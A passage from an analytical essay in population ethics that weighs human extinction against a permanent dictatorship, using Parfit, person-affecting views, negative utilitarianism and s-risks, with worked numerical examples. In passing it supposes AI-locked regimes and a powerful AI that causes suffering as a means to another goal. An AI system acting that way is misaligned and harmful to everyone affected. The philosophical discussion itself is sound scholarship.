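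In *The Precipice*, Ord also appeals to the past, taking up Edmund Burke's idea that society is a partnership between the dead, the living and those not yet born. Earlier generations built up our knowledge, institutions and art. We cannot repay them, but we can look after this inheritance, add to it and hand it on to people who will do the same. If we let humanity go extinct, we fail both our ancestors and our descendants. The Controllers deliberately fail them too. They leave plenty of descendants, but keep Shakespeare and the Bible locked in a safe where only a few people can read them. The books in the safe and the dissidents on the islands could help people rebuild a culture if the regime ever falls, but they are of little use if it is permanent.

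A locked-in regime can preserve much more than Huxley's World State does without being any happier. The Soviet Union kept its orchestras, physicists and, for the most part, families. A permanent Soviet world state might have been much less pleasant to live in than the World State, yet someone who cares about what humanity hands down could reasonably prefer it. Pluralists therefore cannot rank tyrannies by how pleasant they are to live under, and some may think a harsh regime is better than extinction but a pleasant one is worse.

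### How people judge extinction

Pluralists usually weigh goods by judgement, so it helps to know how other people judge. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, first asked 183 Americans whether human extinction would be bad, and 78 per cent said yes. They then adapted a question from the philosopher Derek Parfit to test whether people find extinction "uniquely bad". Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80 per cent of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. Most ranked them in that order, from best to worst, and these participants then said whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. The study counted anyone who chose the latter as finding extinction uniquely bad.

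The researchers gave different groups different versions of the question. In one, the victims were zebras. In another, the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them. The researchers reminded a third group to consider the long-term consequences, and told a fourth that the future would be a utopia if humanity survived. The main samples were 1,251 people in Britain and 855 in the United States. The researchers also gave the plain and utopia versions to 196 Oxford students and to 71 people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause.

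| Version of the question | Britain | United States | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Plain | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterilization | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

The percentages are the shares who found extinction uniquely bad among those who gave the expected ranking. In the plain version, most people in the three general samples did not find it uniquely bad. Schubert and colleagues think this is partly because people focus on the victims, and a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of humanity has nearly as many victims as one that kills everyone. The results of the zebra and sterilization versions support this, although the effect of sterilization in the American sample was not quite statistically significant. People also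 seem to overlook the future unless someone mentions it. A short reminder doubled the share in both countries, so answers to the plain question may not match what people would think after more reflection.

The utopia version had the largest effect. It described a very long future that was better than today "in every conceivable way", without war, crime or sadness. This suggests that many people think extinction is worse when it prevents a better future. In the survey of 183 Americans, those who expected a better future also judged extinction to be worse. But the description does not separate happiness from freedom, since a future that is better in every way would presumably have more of both. Participants also read that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture, which was not in the reminder version. Some may have been responding to that loss, as Ord would, and not to the lost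 happiness.

More recent surveys give some support to this reading. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports surveys of two American samples of 185 and 251 people and a Chinese sample of 143. In each, between 66 and 70 per cent thought that extinction within the next hundred years would be bad, 7 to 9 per cent thought it would be good, and the rest thought neither. Participants gave the most weight to three reasons for thinking it bad: the loss of all human progress, the failure of our duty to protect future generations, and the pain of the people who died. The first two are close to the concerns of Scheffler and Ord, and neither depends only on how many happy lives there will be.

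Neither team asked people in its main experiments to compare extinction with a permanent dystopia, and no published study seems to have done so. Researchers could easily adapt the utopia version by telling one group that the survivors will be happy but conditioned from birth to accept their lives, and another that they will be free but only as happy as people are today. If participants thought extinction would be a much smaller loss in the conditioned world, even though its people were happier, that would be good evidence that they value freedom for its own sake. Asking them directly whether the conditioned world would be better or worse than no people at all would show how many treat freedom as a threshold.

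## Parfit's nuclear war: who is harmed by extinction and who by a dictatorship

Schubert and colleagues adapted a question that Parfit asked in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see a greater difference between peace and the first war than between the two wars. He thought the second difference was "very much greater", because civilization began only a few thousand years ago and the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years. Civilization so far may therefore be only a tiny part of its possible history, like a fraction of a second in a day.

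Parfit expected two groups to agree with him. Classical utilitarians, who hold the total view, would regret the lost happiness. The second group cares little about the sum of happiness but a great deal about science, art and progress towards a just world. They would regret losing the highest achievements in these areas, which would have come in later centuries. People with person-affecting views belong to neither group, because they judge each outcome by whom it harms.

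### The two wars

Suppose 8 billion people are alive, each with 40 years left at an average wellbeing of 0.6. If a year at full flourishing counts as one unit, their remaining lives are worth 8 × 10⁹ × 40 × 0.6 = 1.92 × 10¹¹ units. The first war destroys 99 per cent of that. If the 80 million survivors restore the population and civilization then lasts a billion years, the second war destroys a further 4.8 × 10¹⁸ units, about 25 million times as much as the first.

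Parfit's ranking is less secure if the survivors' civilization would not last long. In the simplest model that Thorstad discusses in *High risk, low reward*, every century has the same value and the same risk of extinction. If that risk is 20 per cent, the expected value of the future is only four centuries' worth. Four centuries at full population are worth 1.92 × 10¹² units, still ten times what the first war destroys. But if the population stayed at 80 million, they would be worth only 1.92 × 10¹⁰ units, and the first difference would be greater even on the total view.

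On a person-affecting view, the first difference is greater however long civilization would have lasted. The people who would have lived in later centuries never exist, so the second war is not worse for them. It adds only the deaths of the last 80 million people, who lose 1.92 × 10⁹ units, a ninety-ninth of what the first war's victims lose. Narveson accepted the implications of this view. According to *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (Torres, 2025), he saw nothing bad in people freely deciding not to have children, even if humanity died out as a result, and concluded that we have no obligation to perpetuate the species.

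These sums treat death as a loss of the years that would have followed. According to Mogensen, this is the most widely accepted account of why death harms the person who dies, but it requires care about what would have happened otherwise. He considers a young person who steps off the kerb and is killed by a bus. If the bus had hit her without killing her that day, she might have died of her injuries a few weeks later, so her death would seem to have deprived her of very little. The sensible comparison is with a life in which the bus never hits her. Similarly, the figure of 40 years compares the war with a world at peace, even if another war was likely to follow soon.

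### A dictatorship in place of the first war

McMahan (1986) thought the old question of whether it is better to be red or dead was too narrow, mainly because it leaves out future generations. Parfit's question can include them if we replace the war that kills 99 per cent with a permanent world dictatorship. Suppose the dictatorship rules as many people as a free world would have had, at an average welfare of +0.1.

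Both groups who agreed with Parfit about the wars now have reason to think that the difference between peace and dictatorship is greater than the difference between dictatorship and extinction. On the total view, a year of life in the free world is worth 0.5 more than a year under the regime, which is worth only 0.1 more than nothing, so the first difference is five times the second. Those who care about science, art and justice lose nearly everything they value under the dictatorship if the rulers suppress all three, and because the regime is permanent, its subjects can't rebuild as the survivors of a war could.

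Someone with a person-affecting view has to ask whom the regime makes worse off. The people alive at the takeover clearly are worse off, but it is much less clear that their descendants are.

### People who owe their existence to the regime

Parfit sets out the difficulty in *The Non-Identity Problem* (1984), an extract from the same book. Each of us grew from a particular egg and sperm, so if our parents had conceived more than a month earlier or later, they would have had a different child. Anything that affects whom people marry, or when they conceive, therefore affects who is born. Even a change of economic policy would do this. Parfit thinks it plausible that, after one or two centuries, no one alive in the community would have existed if it had chosen the other policy. He also asks how many of us would exist if nobody had invented railways and cars. A dictatorship that took over the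 world would disrupt people's lives far more than an economic policy, so nearly everyone conceived after its first few months would owe their existence to it.

Parfit's main example is a community that uses up its resources instead of conserving them. The quality of life is slightly higher for two centuries, then much lower for many centuries than it would have been with conservation. The people living in those later centuries still have lives worth living, and they would never have existed if the community had conserved, so the choice is worse for none of them. Some writers conclude that there is nothing wrong with the choice. Parfit thinks there must be an objection, but it cannot be that the community has harmed these people.

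A permanent regime at +0.1 has the same structure. Someone born in its five-hundredth year may hate it, but if her life is worth living, she cannot say that the founders made her worse off. Parfit thinks we can reasonably take either view on whether causing someone to exist benefits them. Depending on the view, the founders either benefited her or left her neither better nor worse off.

She can still complain about the people who rule her now. In *Energy Policy and the Further Future*, Parfit describes a technician who is too lazy to check a tank of nuclear waste, which leaks two centuries later and kills thousands of people. The same people would have been born whether or not he checked it, so he has harmed them. Similarly, an official who refuses to release a prisoner harms her, because she already exists and would be better off free. But suppose the founders handed the regime to machines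 that nobody can alter. No living official could then release her, and the only people to blame would be founders without whom she would never have been born. On a strict person-affecting view, making oppression permanent could leave its later victims with nobody to complain about.

To explain what is wrong in such cases, Parfit suggests that if the same number of people would ever live in two outcomes, the one in which people are worse off is worse. This principle ranks a free world above a dictatorship of the same size, even though the two have different inhabitants. But it does not compare either of them with extinction, in which far fewer people ever live. Parfit looked for a wider theory that would cover such comparisons and said he had not found one. He thought officials deciding whether to expand nuclear energy might choose better if they wrongly believed that a risky policy would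 harm the people it later killed, so he wrote that the problem should, if possible, be concealed from them.

### Counting only people alive at the takeover

If the founders harm only people who are already alive, we can compare extinction with dictatorship by what these 8 billion people lose over their remaining 40 years.

| Outcome | Average wellbeing over the 40 years | Loss | Break-even ratio |
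|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Free world | 0.6 | 0 | – |
| A war kills everyone | – | 1.92 × 10¹¹ | – |
| Regime, mild | +0.1 | 1.6 × 10¹¹ | 1.2 |
| Regime, bad | −0.1 | 2.24 × 10¹¹ | 0.86 |

These figures would be the same whether the regime fell on the day the last of these people died or lasted a million years. Russell's main point, that a tyranny may end but extinction is permanent, matters here only if the regime might fall within their lifetimes. If it fell after 20 years and the free world then resumed, the losses would halve and the ratios would double.

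The total view gives the same ratios if humanity stays on Earth and every later generation matches the first in size and quality of life. Both losses are then multiplied by the same number of generations, so the ratio for the mild regime is still 0.6 ÷ 0.5 = 1.2. People can therefore accept the same risk of tyranny even if they disagree enormously about how much is at stake.

The total and person-affecting views stop agreeing when later generations live differently from the first. MacAskill expected a lasting regime to design subjects who endorse it. Suppose the founding generation resents the regime and lives at −0.1, while its designed successors live contentedly at +0.5. Over a million years, the founding generation barely affects the total, and the ratio is 0.6 ÷ 0.1 = 6. If only people alive at the takeover count, the ratio is still 0.86. A planner who holds the total view would therefore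 accept six times as much risk of this regime as of extinction, while one who holds the person-affecting view would accept slightly less risk of the regime than of extinction.

As with the standstill, forty years may be far too low a figure. A blog post, *person affecting views may be dominated* (2019), points out that technology might extend people's lives and also speed up their thinking, so that they experience more in each year. If everyone alive could have had another thousand years at 0.6, each of them would lose 600 units in a war instead of 24. Under a regime that gave them the same thousand years at −0.1, each would lose 700, so the ratio would still be 0.86. But if the regime fell after a century, each would lose only 70, so with lives this long, permanence matters even to people who care only about those already alive.

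### The asymmetry

Many people with person-affecting views accept the asymmetry, so they count the misery of later generations but not their happiness. This can completely change the comparison for them.

Suppose the regime always has 8 billion subjects, a billion in prison camps at −0.5 and 7 billion outside at +0.2. The average is slightly above +0.1, so the people alive at the takeover lose about as much as under the mild regime. Over a million years, the camps add a loss of 10⁹ × 10⁶ × 0.5 = 5 × 10¹⁴ units, about 2,600 times what everyone alive would lose in a war. A singleton would therefore be better only if its risk of becoming such a regime was less than 1/2,600 of the multipolar world's risk of extinction.

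The ranking now depends on how long the regime lasts. The mild regime begins 3.2 × 10¹⁰ units better than extinction, but later prisoners add 5 × 10⁸ units of misery a year, so the regime becomes worse than extinction after 64 years of their suffering. On the total view, the same million years are worth about 9 × 10¹⁴ units, and the regime is much better than extinction.

The asymmetry is hard to defend by comparing lives with nonexistence. If existing cannot be better for a happy person than never existing, it seems it cannot be worse for a miserable one. Defenders can reply that a prisoner's life is bad for her whatever we compare it with, and base their case on her complaint against whoever created her. This reply is coherent, but defenders who make it must give up the idea that one outcome is worse than another only if it is worse for someone.

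The asymmetry could also favor extinction over a free society. In a free world of 8 billion, suppose one person in a million lives at −0.5. These 8,000 people add 4,000 units of misery a year. After 48 million years, that comes to 1.92 × 10¹¹ units, as much as everyone alive today would lose in a war. If humanity could expect to last longer than that, killing everyone now would be the lesser evil, which few defenders of the asymmetry would accept.

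One way to avoid this problem is to let later happiness cancel later misery but count for nothing more. The free world's happiness far outweighs its misery, so the misery no longer counts. Mogensen argues in another paper, *Do not go gentle*, that the asymmetry does not support anti-natalism, the view that it is wrong to have children.

But if contentment can cancel misery, it also does so under the regime with the camps, where the 7 billion people outside them enjoy 1.4 × 10⁹ units a year, nearly three times the misery inside. Later generations then count for nothing overall, and the break-even ratio returns to about 1.2. Anyone who accepts the asymmetry must decide whether contentment outside the camps can make up for misery inside them. If it can, a permanent regime of this kind is no worse than one that lasts 40 years. Otherwise, even a free world may eventually contain enough misery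 to count as worse than extinction.

### Extinction without killing

The loss of 1.92 × 10¹¹ units comes from killing everyone, which is only one way for humanity to end. Torres distinguishes the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct. On what Torres calls equivalence views, including Torres's own, extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths in the process. On further-loss views, such as Parfit's, the absence of people afterwards is also bad. On both kinds of view, a catastrophe is worse the more people it kills. When the last person dies, the badness stops increasing on an equivalence view but jumps on a further-loss view, by an amount that depends on how good the future would have been.

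The two kinds of view disagree most sharply about an extinction in which nobody dies early. The utilitarian Henry Sidgwick saw nothing obviously wrong with celibacy, but thought a universal refusal to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes". On an equivalence view, such a refusal would not be bad at all if everyone chose it freely.

Universal childlessness might still make life worse for the last generation, because they would have no younger people to look after them and, if Scheffler is right, many of their projects would lose their point. If this lowered their average wellbeing from 0.6 to 0.5 over 40 years, they would lose 3.2 × 10¹⁰ units, a sixth of what they would lose in a war. They would lose five times as much under a regime that kept their average wellbeing at +0.1 as they would from childlessness. On a person-affecting view that counts only people already alive,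 a mild dictatorship is therefore a lesser evil than a war that kills everyone, but a much greater evil than universal childlessness. Extinction in a multipolar world is more likely to involve killing, so the figure for the war is usually the relevant one.

Like extinction, a dictatorship has a process, the takeover, and a state that follows it. After extinction, nobody is left to harm, but a dictatorship has living subjects it can harm for as long as it lasts. Someone who thinks that being extinct does not matter can therefore still think that living under the regime matters a great deal.

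Elizabeth Finneron-Burns's *What's wrong with human extinction?* (2017) reaches a similar view of extinction from contractualism. On the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's version of this theory, an act is wrong if it violates a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. Finneron-Burns considers four reasons why extinction might be wrong: it would prevent millions of people from being born, mean the loss of rational life and civilization, cause existing people pain or death, and cause them psychological trauma. She argues that a contractualist may count only the last two, so causing extinction would not be wrong if nobody suffered against their will, for instance because everyone had chosen not to have children.

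By the same test, people in prison camps could reject a principle that allowed anyone to found the regime. But contractualists usually compare individual complaints without adding them together. A million years of camps would contain far more prisoners than the first 40 years, but the strongest single complaint need not be any stronger. On this approach, the regime would be more objectionable than a war if its worst-treated prisoner had a stronger complaint than the person who loses most in the war. The regime's permanence would again make no difference, even though the later prisoners count.

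Beard and Kaczmarek (2020), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, reject part of this argument. They say that contractualism itself allows its supporters to give weight to people who might never exist, so Finneron-Burns and Frick need a separate argument for leaving these people out. The usual argument is that people who will never exist cannot object to a principle. If Beard and Kaczmarek are right, contractualists could object to universal childlessness on behalf of the people it would prevent from existing. They would also have more reason to prefer a mild dictatorship to extinction, because the dictatorship would at least give billions of people lives worth living.

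### Caring about the long future

In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) agree that early extinction is in itself "at worst neutral" on views with a person-affecting spirit, but they think people who hold such views can still care about the distant future. One of their examples is preventing an authoritarian world regime from being locked in with the help of AI. Huge numbers of people may live in the future whether or not such a regime takes power, so preventing it would make lives better without much changing how many there are. They think almost any plausible view will count this as an improvement.

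This works only if we can compare outcomes with different inhabitants. Narrow person-affecting approaches treat such outcomes as incomparable, so we cannot use them to rank the regime below a free world with other people in it. Greaves and MacAskill consider these approaches implausible for that reason. On wide approaches, we match people in one outcome with people in the other, even if they are not the same people, and compare wellbeing within each pair. If one population is larger, we match the smaller one to part of it.

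Neutrality about extra lives is also hard to define. *Neutrality about Longtermism and Danaë's Additions* quotes the philosopher Katie Steele's formulation, that it is neither better nor worse for nobody to exist than for someone with positive welfare to exist. If this meant that the two were equally good, a person at +0.1 and a person at +0.6 would each be exactly as good as nobody, and so as good as each other. It would then not matter whether future people lived under the regime or in freedom. Defenders of neutrality must therefore say that a world with an extra happy person and a world without her are not fully comparable.

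In *A non-identity dilemma for person-affecting views*, Thornley argues that neither narrow nor wide views succeed. Narrow views must accept at least one of three implausible verdicts in an expanded version of Parfit's problem, and wide views face problems in a version with two choices instead of one. Rejecting concern for the long term on principle also leads to difficulties. In *How to neglect the long term*, Wilkinson proves several impossibility results for people who do this, and suspects that rejecting such concern creates worse theoretical problems than accepting it.

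The wide approach creates a further problem when we must choose between risking extinction and risking dictatorship. Suppose that a free world and a regime at +0.1 would each have 8 billion inhabitants for a million years. If we match their populations, the regime is worse than the free world by 8 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 = 4 × 10¹⁵ units. But if we compare the free world with extinction by war, we can match only the people alive at the start, who lose 1.92 × 10¹¹ units. Relative to the free world, the loss from the regime is therefore about 21,000 times the loss from extinction. Yet the regime is better than extinction when we compare the two directly, because the people alive at the start would rather live at +0.1 than die, and their descendants' lives are not bad.

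Suppose that a singleton has a 1 per cent chance of becoming this regime, and a multipolar world has a 1 per cent chance of extinction. Otherwise, each leads to the same free future. If we compare expected losses from the free future, we should choose the multipolar world. But imagine that a single draw from a hundred lottery tickets settles what happens in either case. With ninety-nine tickets, both choices lead to the free future. With the last, the singleton leads to the regime and the multipolar world leads to extinction, which is worse. The singleton is therefore never the worse choice and is sometimes the better one, even though its expected loss is greater.

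Greaves and MacAskill note that person-affecting theories, as philosophers usually state them, do not cover risk, and that it is not obvious how to extend them to do so. One option is to compare extinction and the mild regime directly, instead of comparing each with the free future. We would then prefer a risk of the mild regime to an equal risk of extinction. This agrees with the reasoning about the lottery tickets, but it leaves out the wellbeing that later generations lose under the regime, which was the reason for caring about its permanence.

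## Ending the world to end suffering: Smart's argument and its successors

People who count the misery of later generations but not their happiness may have to conclude that even a free world becomes worse than extinction if it lasts long enough. In 1958 Smart, a philosopher at the University of London, used a conclusion of this kind as an objection to negative utilitarianism. Since then, writers who give priority to preventing suffering have had to say whether they would end the world if they could.

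### Smart's ruler

Karl Popper proposed replacing the greatest happiness principle with a negative one, "the least amount of avoidable suffering for all". R. N. Smart, in *Negative Utilitarianism* (1958), asks what this would require of a ruler with a weapon that could destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. Everyone alive is certain to suffer somewhat before dying naturally. The weapon would prevent all that suffering and cause none, so under Popper's principle the ruler would have a duty to use it. Smart thinks we would certainly call using it wicked.

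The argument does not depend on how bad the world is, since the ruler would have the same duty even if nobody suffered more than an occasional toothache.

Popper had two further principles, which Smart summarises as "Tolerate the tolerant" and "No tyranny", and a ruler who kills everyone seems to break both. Smart replies that we oppose tyranny because even a benevolent one leads to misery in the long run, and nobody would be alive to suffer that misery after the weapon goes off. If the two principles are meant to hold regardless of their effect on suffering, they conflict with the duty to minimise it, and Smart thinks anyone who took that duty seriously would let it prevail. This last step works only against people who give reducing suffering absolute priority. Popper could have held that no ruler may make such a decision for everyone, however much suffering it would prevent, but that would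 have made him a kind of pluralist.

Nobody can stop Smart's ruler, so he is effectively a singleton. He is an exception to the pattern that links extinction with multipolar worlds, because he would end humanity on purpose.

### From a weight on suffering to absolute priority

Most suffering-focused views are weaker than the one Smart attacked. The simplest gives suffering a fixed extra weight, k:

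value = happiness − k × suffering

Happiness here is the total of all wellbeing above the neutral level, and suffering is the total below it. If k is 1, this is the total view. *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (David Althaus and Lukas Gloor, Center on Long-Term Risk, 2016) uses the term "normative exchange rate" for how much happiness it takes to counterbalance a given amount of suffering.

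On a threshold view, happiness can make up for mild suffering, but some suffering is so bad that no amount of happiness can. The Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius held such a view. According to Knutsson's *The world destruction argument* (2019), Hedenius raised the world-destruction objection against his own theory in 1955, three years before Smart.

Some people who give suffering absolute priority believe happiness has no value, so they consider a paradise without suffering exactly as good as an empty world. Others use happiness to break ties between worlds with equal suffering, so they consider the paradise better.

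Knutsson finds it appealing to give happiness no weight, because he doubts that there is any positive wellbeing. When he examines the best moments of his life, he finds mainly relief, and nothing he would place above neutral. If he is right, no life can rise above neutral, and an empty world is as good as a world can be. He thinks people who report positive experiences classify experiences differently than he does. He does not say they are mistaken, and he is unsure what more either side can say.

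Ord has claimed that negative utilitarianism, the theory that we should only minimise suffering, has little support among philosophers. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique of Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* responds by citing Knutsson's list of counterexamples. The list includes J. W. N. Watkins, who described himself as "sort of negative utilitarian", and Gustaf Arrhenius and Krister Bykvist, who placed themselves in the negative utilitarian family. Knutsson also lists Arrhenius and Bykvist among the philosophers who have endorsed the world-destruction argument. A philosopher can consistently endorse that argument and stay in the negative utilitarian family by rejecting absolute priority for reducing suffering and keeping a weaker view.

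### How much weight condemns a regime, and how much condemns a good future

A permanent regime might have 90 per cent of life at +0.3 and the other 10 per cent, in the prison camps, at −0.5. An average person-year then contains 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 of happiness and 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 of suffering. If suffering counts k times as much as happiness, the regime is worth 0.27 − 0.05k per person-year, which is worse than extinction, at zero, when k exceeds 5.4.

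In a good future, 99.9 per cent of life might be at +0.8 and 0.1 per cent at −0.5. The value of that future is 0.7992 − 0.0005k, which is negative only when k exceeds about 1,600. In both cases the critical weight is the ratio of happiness to suffering. The table assumes that the regime and the good future are the same size.

| Weight on suffering (k) | Regime | Good future | Break-even ratio |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
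| 1 | +0.22 | +0.80 | 1.4 |
| 5.4 | 0 | +0.80 | 1 |
| 10 | −0.23 | +0.79 | 0.78 |
| 100 | −4.7 | +0.75 | 0.14 |
| 1,000 | −50 | +0.30 | 0.006 |
| 2,000 | −100 | −0.20 | None |

At weights between 5.4 and 1,600, only the regime is worse than extinction. People with weights in this range still regard extinction as a loss, but the higher their weight, the less risk of the regime they will accept to avoid it. At a weight of 100, a singleton is the better choice only if its risk of becoming the regime is less than about a seventh of the multipolar world's risk of extinction. Above 1,600, extinction is better than even the good future, so the multipolar world's risk of extinction counts in its favour and there is no break-even ratio.

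These weights are meaningful only relative to a fixed scale of welfare. Someone who rates life in the camps at −5 and uses a weight of 1 gets the same value for the regime, −0.23, as someone who rates it at −0.5 and uses a weight of 10. So a total utilitarian who thinks torture is far more intense than any happiness may agree about the regime with someone who gives suffering extra moral weight.

The rarer and milder the suffering in a good future, the more weight it must be given for that future to count as worse than extinction. In the earlier version of the standstill in which one life in a million was at −5 and the rest were at +0.8, the critical weight is about 160,000.

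Threshold views do not depend on these proportions. If the threshold is at −0.4, happiness cannot compensate for the wretched lives in either the regime or the good future, so both are worse than extinction. If it is at −0.6, no life in either future falls below it, and happiness can outweigh the misery in both. A threshold view ranks the regime, but not the good future, below extinction only if the regime contains a kind of suffering that the good future has abolished, such as torture.

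Any exact threshold also has awkward consequences. With the threshold at −0.5, no amount of happiness could make up for one life at −0.5, but enough happiness could make up for a billion lives at −0.499. Preventing the single life would then matter more than preventing the billion, although each of the billion is almost as bad. A defender can make the threshold vague, or say that the depth of suffering matters more than the number of victims, but a difference of 0.001 in depth seems too small to outweigh a billion victims.

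### Knutsson's reply to Smart

Many critics of negative utilitarianism prefer the total view. Knutsson argues that they cannot use Smart's objection to support that preference, because the total view also implies that killing everyone would sometimes be right. He starts from an argument, which the philosopher Dale Jamieson discussed in 1984, that a utilitarian cannot object to painlessly killing everyone and replacing them with equally happy people.

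Knutsson makes the case harder for total utilitarians by supposing that the victims live in a paradise with no suffering and that their replacements would be slightly happier. Suppose the paradise would have had a constant population of 8 billion for a million years, with an average well-being of 0.80 units per person per year, and the same number of newcomers would average 0.81. The replacement then adds 8 × 10¹⁵ × 0.01 = 8 × 10¹³ units. The 8 billion deaths don't reduce this gain, because the newcomers live at least as well through the years that the victims lose.

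Total utilitarians can answer that their theory recommends killing everyone in fewer situations than negative utilitarianism does. Knutsson thinks this answer is too unclear to help them until they explain how to count possible situations. He also describes cases where only total utilitarianism recommends killing everyone, because the beings who replaced them would have more happiness and also more suffering.

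He then argues that killing to create happiness is more objectionable than killing to prevent suffering. We put down injured animals to end their pain, and we may accept a police officer shooting someone who is about to kill others, but hardly anyone thinks that creating happier beings could justify a killing. The comparison is fair to the total view, but it makes negative utilitarianism look better than it should. The police officer protects people who want protection, whereas Smart's ruler kills people who would rather accept their future toothaches.

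Defenders of either theory can also reply that good utilitarians would train themselves never to consider such acts. Knutsson finds this reply unsatisfactory, because the act could still be right even if a person with the best character would refuse to do it.

Some critics have accepted part of his case. According to the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to Gustafsson's "Against Negative Utilitarianism"*, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson grants that many common objections to negative utilitarianism have counterparts against classical utilitarianism and so do little to decide between the two. He looks for new counterexamples that apply only to the negative version, but the reply argues that his also have classical counterparts.

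Knutsson's argument is about whether killing everyone would be right. He sets aside whether negative utilitarianism gives suffering too much weight, which is the issue that matters for ranking outcomes. The replacement in his paradise leaves a flourishing civilization, while Smart's ruler leaves nothing. We can also remove the killing by imagining that everyone freely decides not to have children. Negative utilitarians must still prefer this to a future of trillions of happy lives and one headache, whereas total utilitarians need not. Knutsson could reply that those lives contain no positive wellbeing to lose, but this requires his unusual account of happiness, which most people will reject.

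*Exit Duty Generator* (Häyry, 2023) revises the theory, replacing suffering with the frustration of needs to avoid a duty to end all sentient life. If people need to go on living, even killing them painlessly frustrates that need. Such a theory might still permit voluntary childlessness.

### Why suffering-focused writers reject violence

Smart's example assumes that the weapon works perfectly and that only suffering matters. Suffering-focused writers give several reasons not to act on the conclusion in the real world.

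If only humans died, wild animals would go on suffering, and Knutsson notes that there would be room for more of them and no humans left who might one day help them. Even if all sentient life on Earth ended, creatures that suffer could evolve again, and another civilization might arise that treated them worse. On the other side, he notes that humans might spread suffering beyond Earth if they survive. He does not try to settle how these considerations weigh against each other, but Smart's simple calculation, in which ending humanity is bound to reduce suffering, leaves most of them out.

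A violent attempt to end the world would also probably fail, and the survivors might build a worse one. Rozendal (2019), in *Uncertainty About the Expected Moral Value of the Long Term*, argues that we should expect catastrophes short of extinction to make the long-term future worse. One reason, which Althaus and Gloor suggest, is that a civilization rebuilt after a disaster might have worse values and more dangerous arms races. The catastrophe itself would also cause enormous suffering.

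Other people's values also matter, because almost everyone else wants humanity to continue and people who care about suffering need their help. Tomasik (2011), in *Risks of astronomical future suffering*, expects space settlement to increase suffering, but recommends working to make that future good if it happens rather than opposing other people's hopes for it. Knutsson adds an argument from decision theory. In a very large universe, a person's choice is some evidence of how similar people elsewhere will choose, so someone who would kill for their own values should expect others to kill for values they detest.

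Moral uncertainty is a further reason against ending the world. Negative utilitarians who admit a fair chance of being wrong about the value of happiness should hesitate to destroy all of it, since the mistake would be irreversible.

These reasons apply less fully to a singleton. Knutsson confines his argument to individuals and says it would look quite different if the agent were a world government. Such a government would have no rival powers to cooperate with, and its subjects might be unable to retaliate. It would still have to worry about wild animals and about being wrong. Anyone designing a world authority therefore has reason to keep it out of the hands of people who would impose a single theory without limits. This applies equally to negative utilitarians who would eliminate humanity and total utilitarians who would replace it with happier beings.

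### Suffering on an astronomical scale

Tomasik's worry about space settlement led to the idea of an s-risk. Althaus and Gloor define s-risks as risks of events that would cause suffering in cosmically significant amounts, where "significant" means relative to expected future suffering. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *S-risks* (2017), a talk by Max Daniel, defines them as risks of severe suffering on a cosmic scale, vastly exceeding all the suffering on Earth so far.

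Daniel calls s-risks the worst existential risks because they could affect all sentient life in the universe and would be worse than death for each victim. He compares the victims to chickens in battery cages, whose lives are so bad that it would have been better not to create them.

An s-risk can occur in a future that is otherwise excellent. Althaus and Gloor imagine an event that creates 10²⁵ unhappy beings in a future with 10³⁵ happy ones. That is more than a quadrillion unhappy beings for every human now alive, but there would still be ten billion happy beings for each unhappy one. If happiness and suffering were equally intense, this future would be worse than extinction only if suffering counted more than ten billion times as much as happiness. Conversely, a permanent dystopia need not be an s-risk. If the regime with the camps ruled 10 billion people on Earth for a million years,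 it would cause 10¹⁵ person-years of misery. The same regime in space, ruling over 10³⁰ person-years of life, would cause 10²⁹ person-years of misery, a hundred trillion times as much.

Cruel rulers are one possible cause. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, Anthony DiGiovanni points to the systematic cruelty of past dictators and warns that malevolent people might gain control of far more powerful technology. Suppose such a ruler kept 99 per cent of his subjects content at +0.5 and tortured the remaining 1 per cent at −5. The total view would rank his regime above extinction, but giving suffering a weight of 10 would put it just below. If the regime filled space, it would contain 10²⁸ person-years of torture.

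Daniel thinks evil intent is only a tiny part of the danger. People might create artificial minds that suffer but cannot tell anyone, or build a powerful AI that causes suffering as a means to some other goal. Conflict between rival powers could also cause suffering. Factory farming shows that suffering can become enormous even when hardly anybody wants it. DiGiovanni reports that meat production killed at least 10 billion land animals a year from 1970 and about 70 billion a year by 2020. The farmers wanted cheap meat, and a world government that wanted cheap labour from artificial minds might be just as indifferent to their suffering.

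Whether artificial minds could suffer is controversial, and no one can estimate these risks with much confidence. Daniel considers them not much less likely than extinction caused by AI, but DiGiovanni writes that the worst of them seem much less likely than human extinction. Althaus and Gloor argue that many separate routes to astronomical suffering can add up to a substantial probability even if each is unlikely. With twenty independent routes that each have a 1 per cent chance, the probability of at least one occurring is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 per cent. However, the routes on their list are not independent, because they share assumptions about space settlement and artificial minds. If those assumptions are wrong, most of the routes are ruled out.

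### Whether survival is good in expectation

Althaus and Gloor compare reducing extinction risk to buying lottery tickets, because nobody knows whether humanity's future would be good or terrible. On this view, reducing the risk is worthwhile only if the expected ratio of happiness to suffering exceeds the ratio one thinks is needed for the happiness to outweigh the suffering. They report that some prominent effective altruists expect a ratio of a million to one. Althaus and Gloor consider this far too high given how little anyone knows.

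Even a small chance of a bad future greatly lowers the ratio. It is about 1,600 in the good future above, but falls to about 800 with a 1 per cent chance of the regime instead, and to about 137 with a 10 per cent chance. A person with a weight of 500 should welcome survival in the first two cases and regret it in the third.

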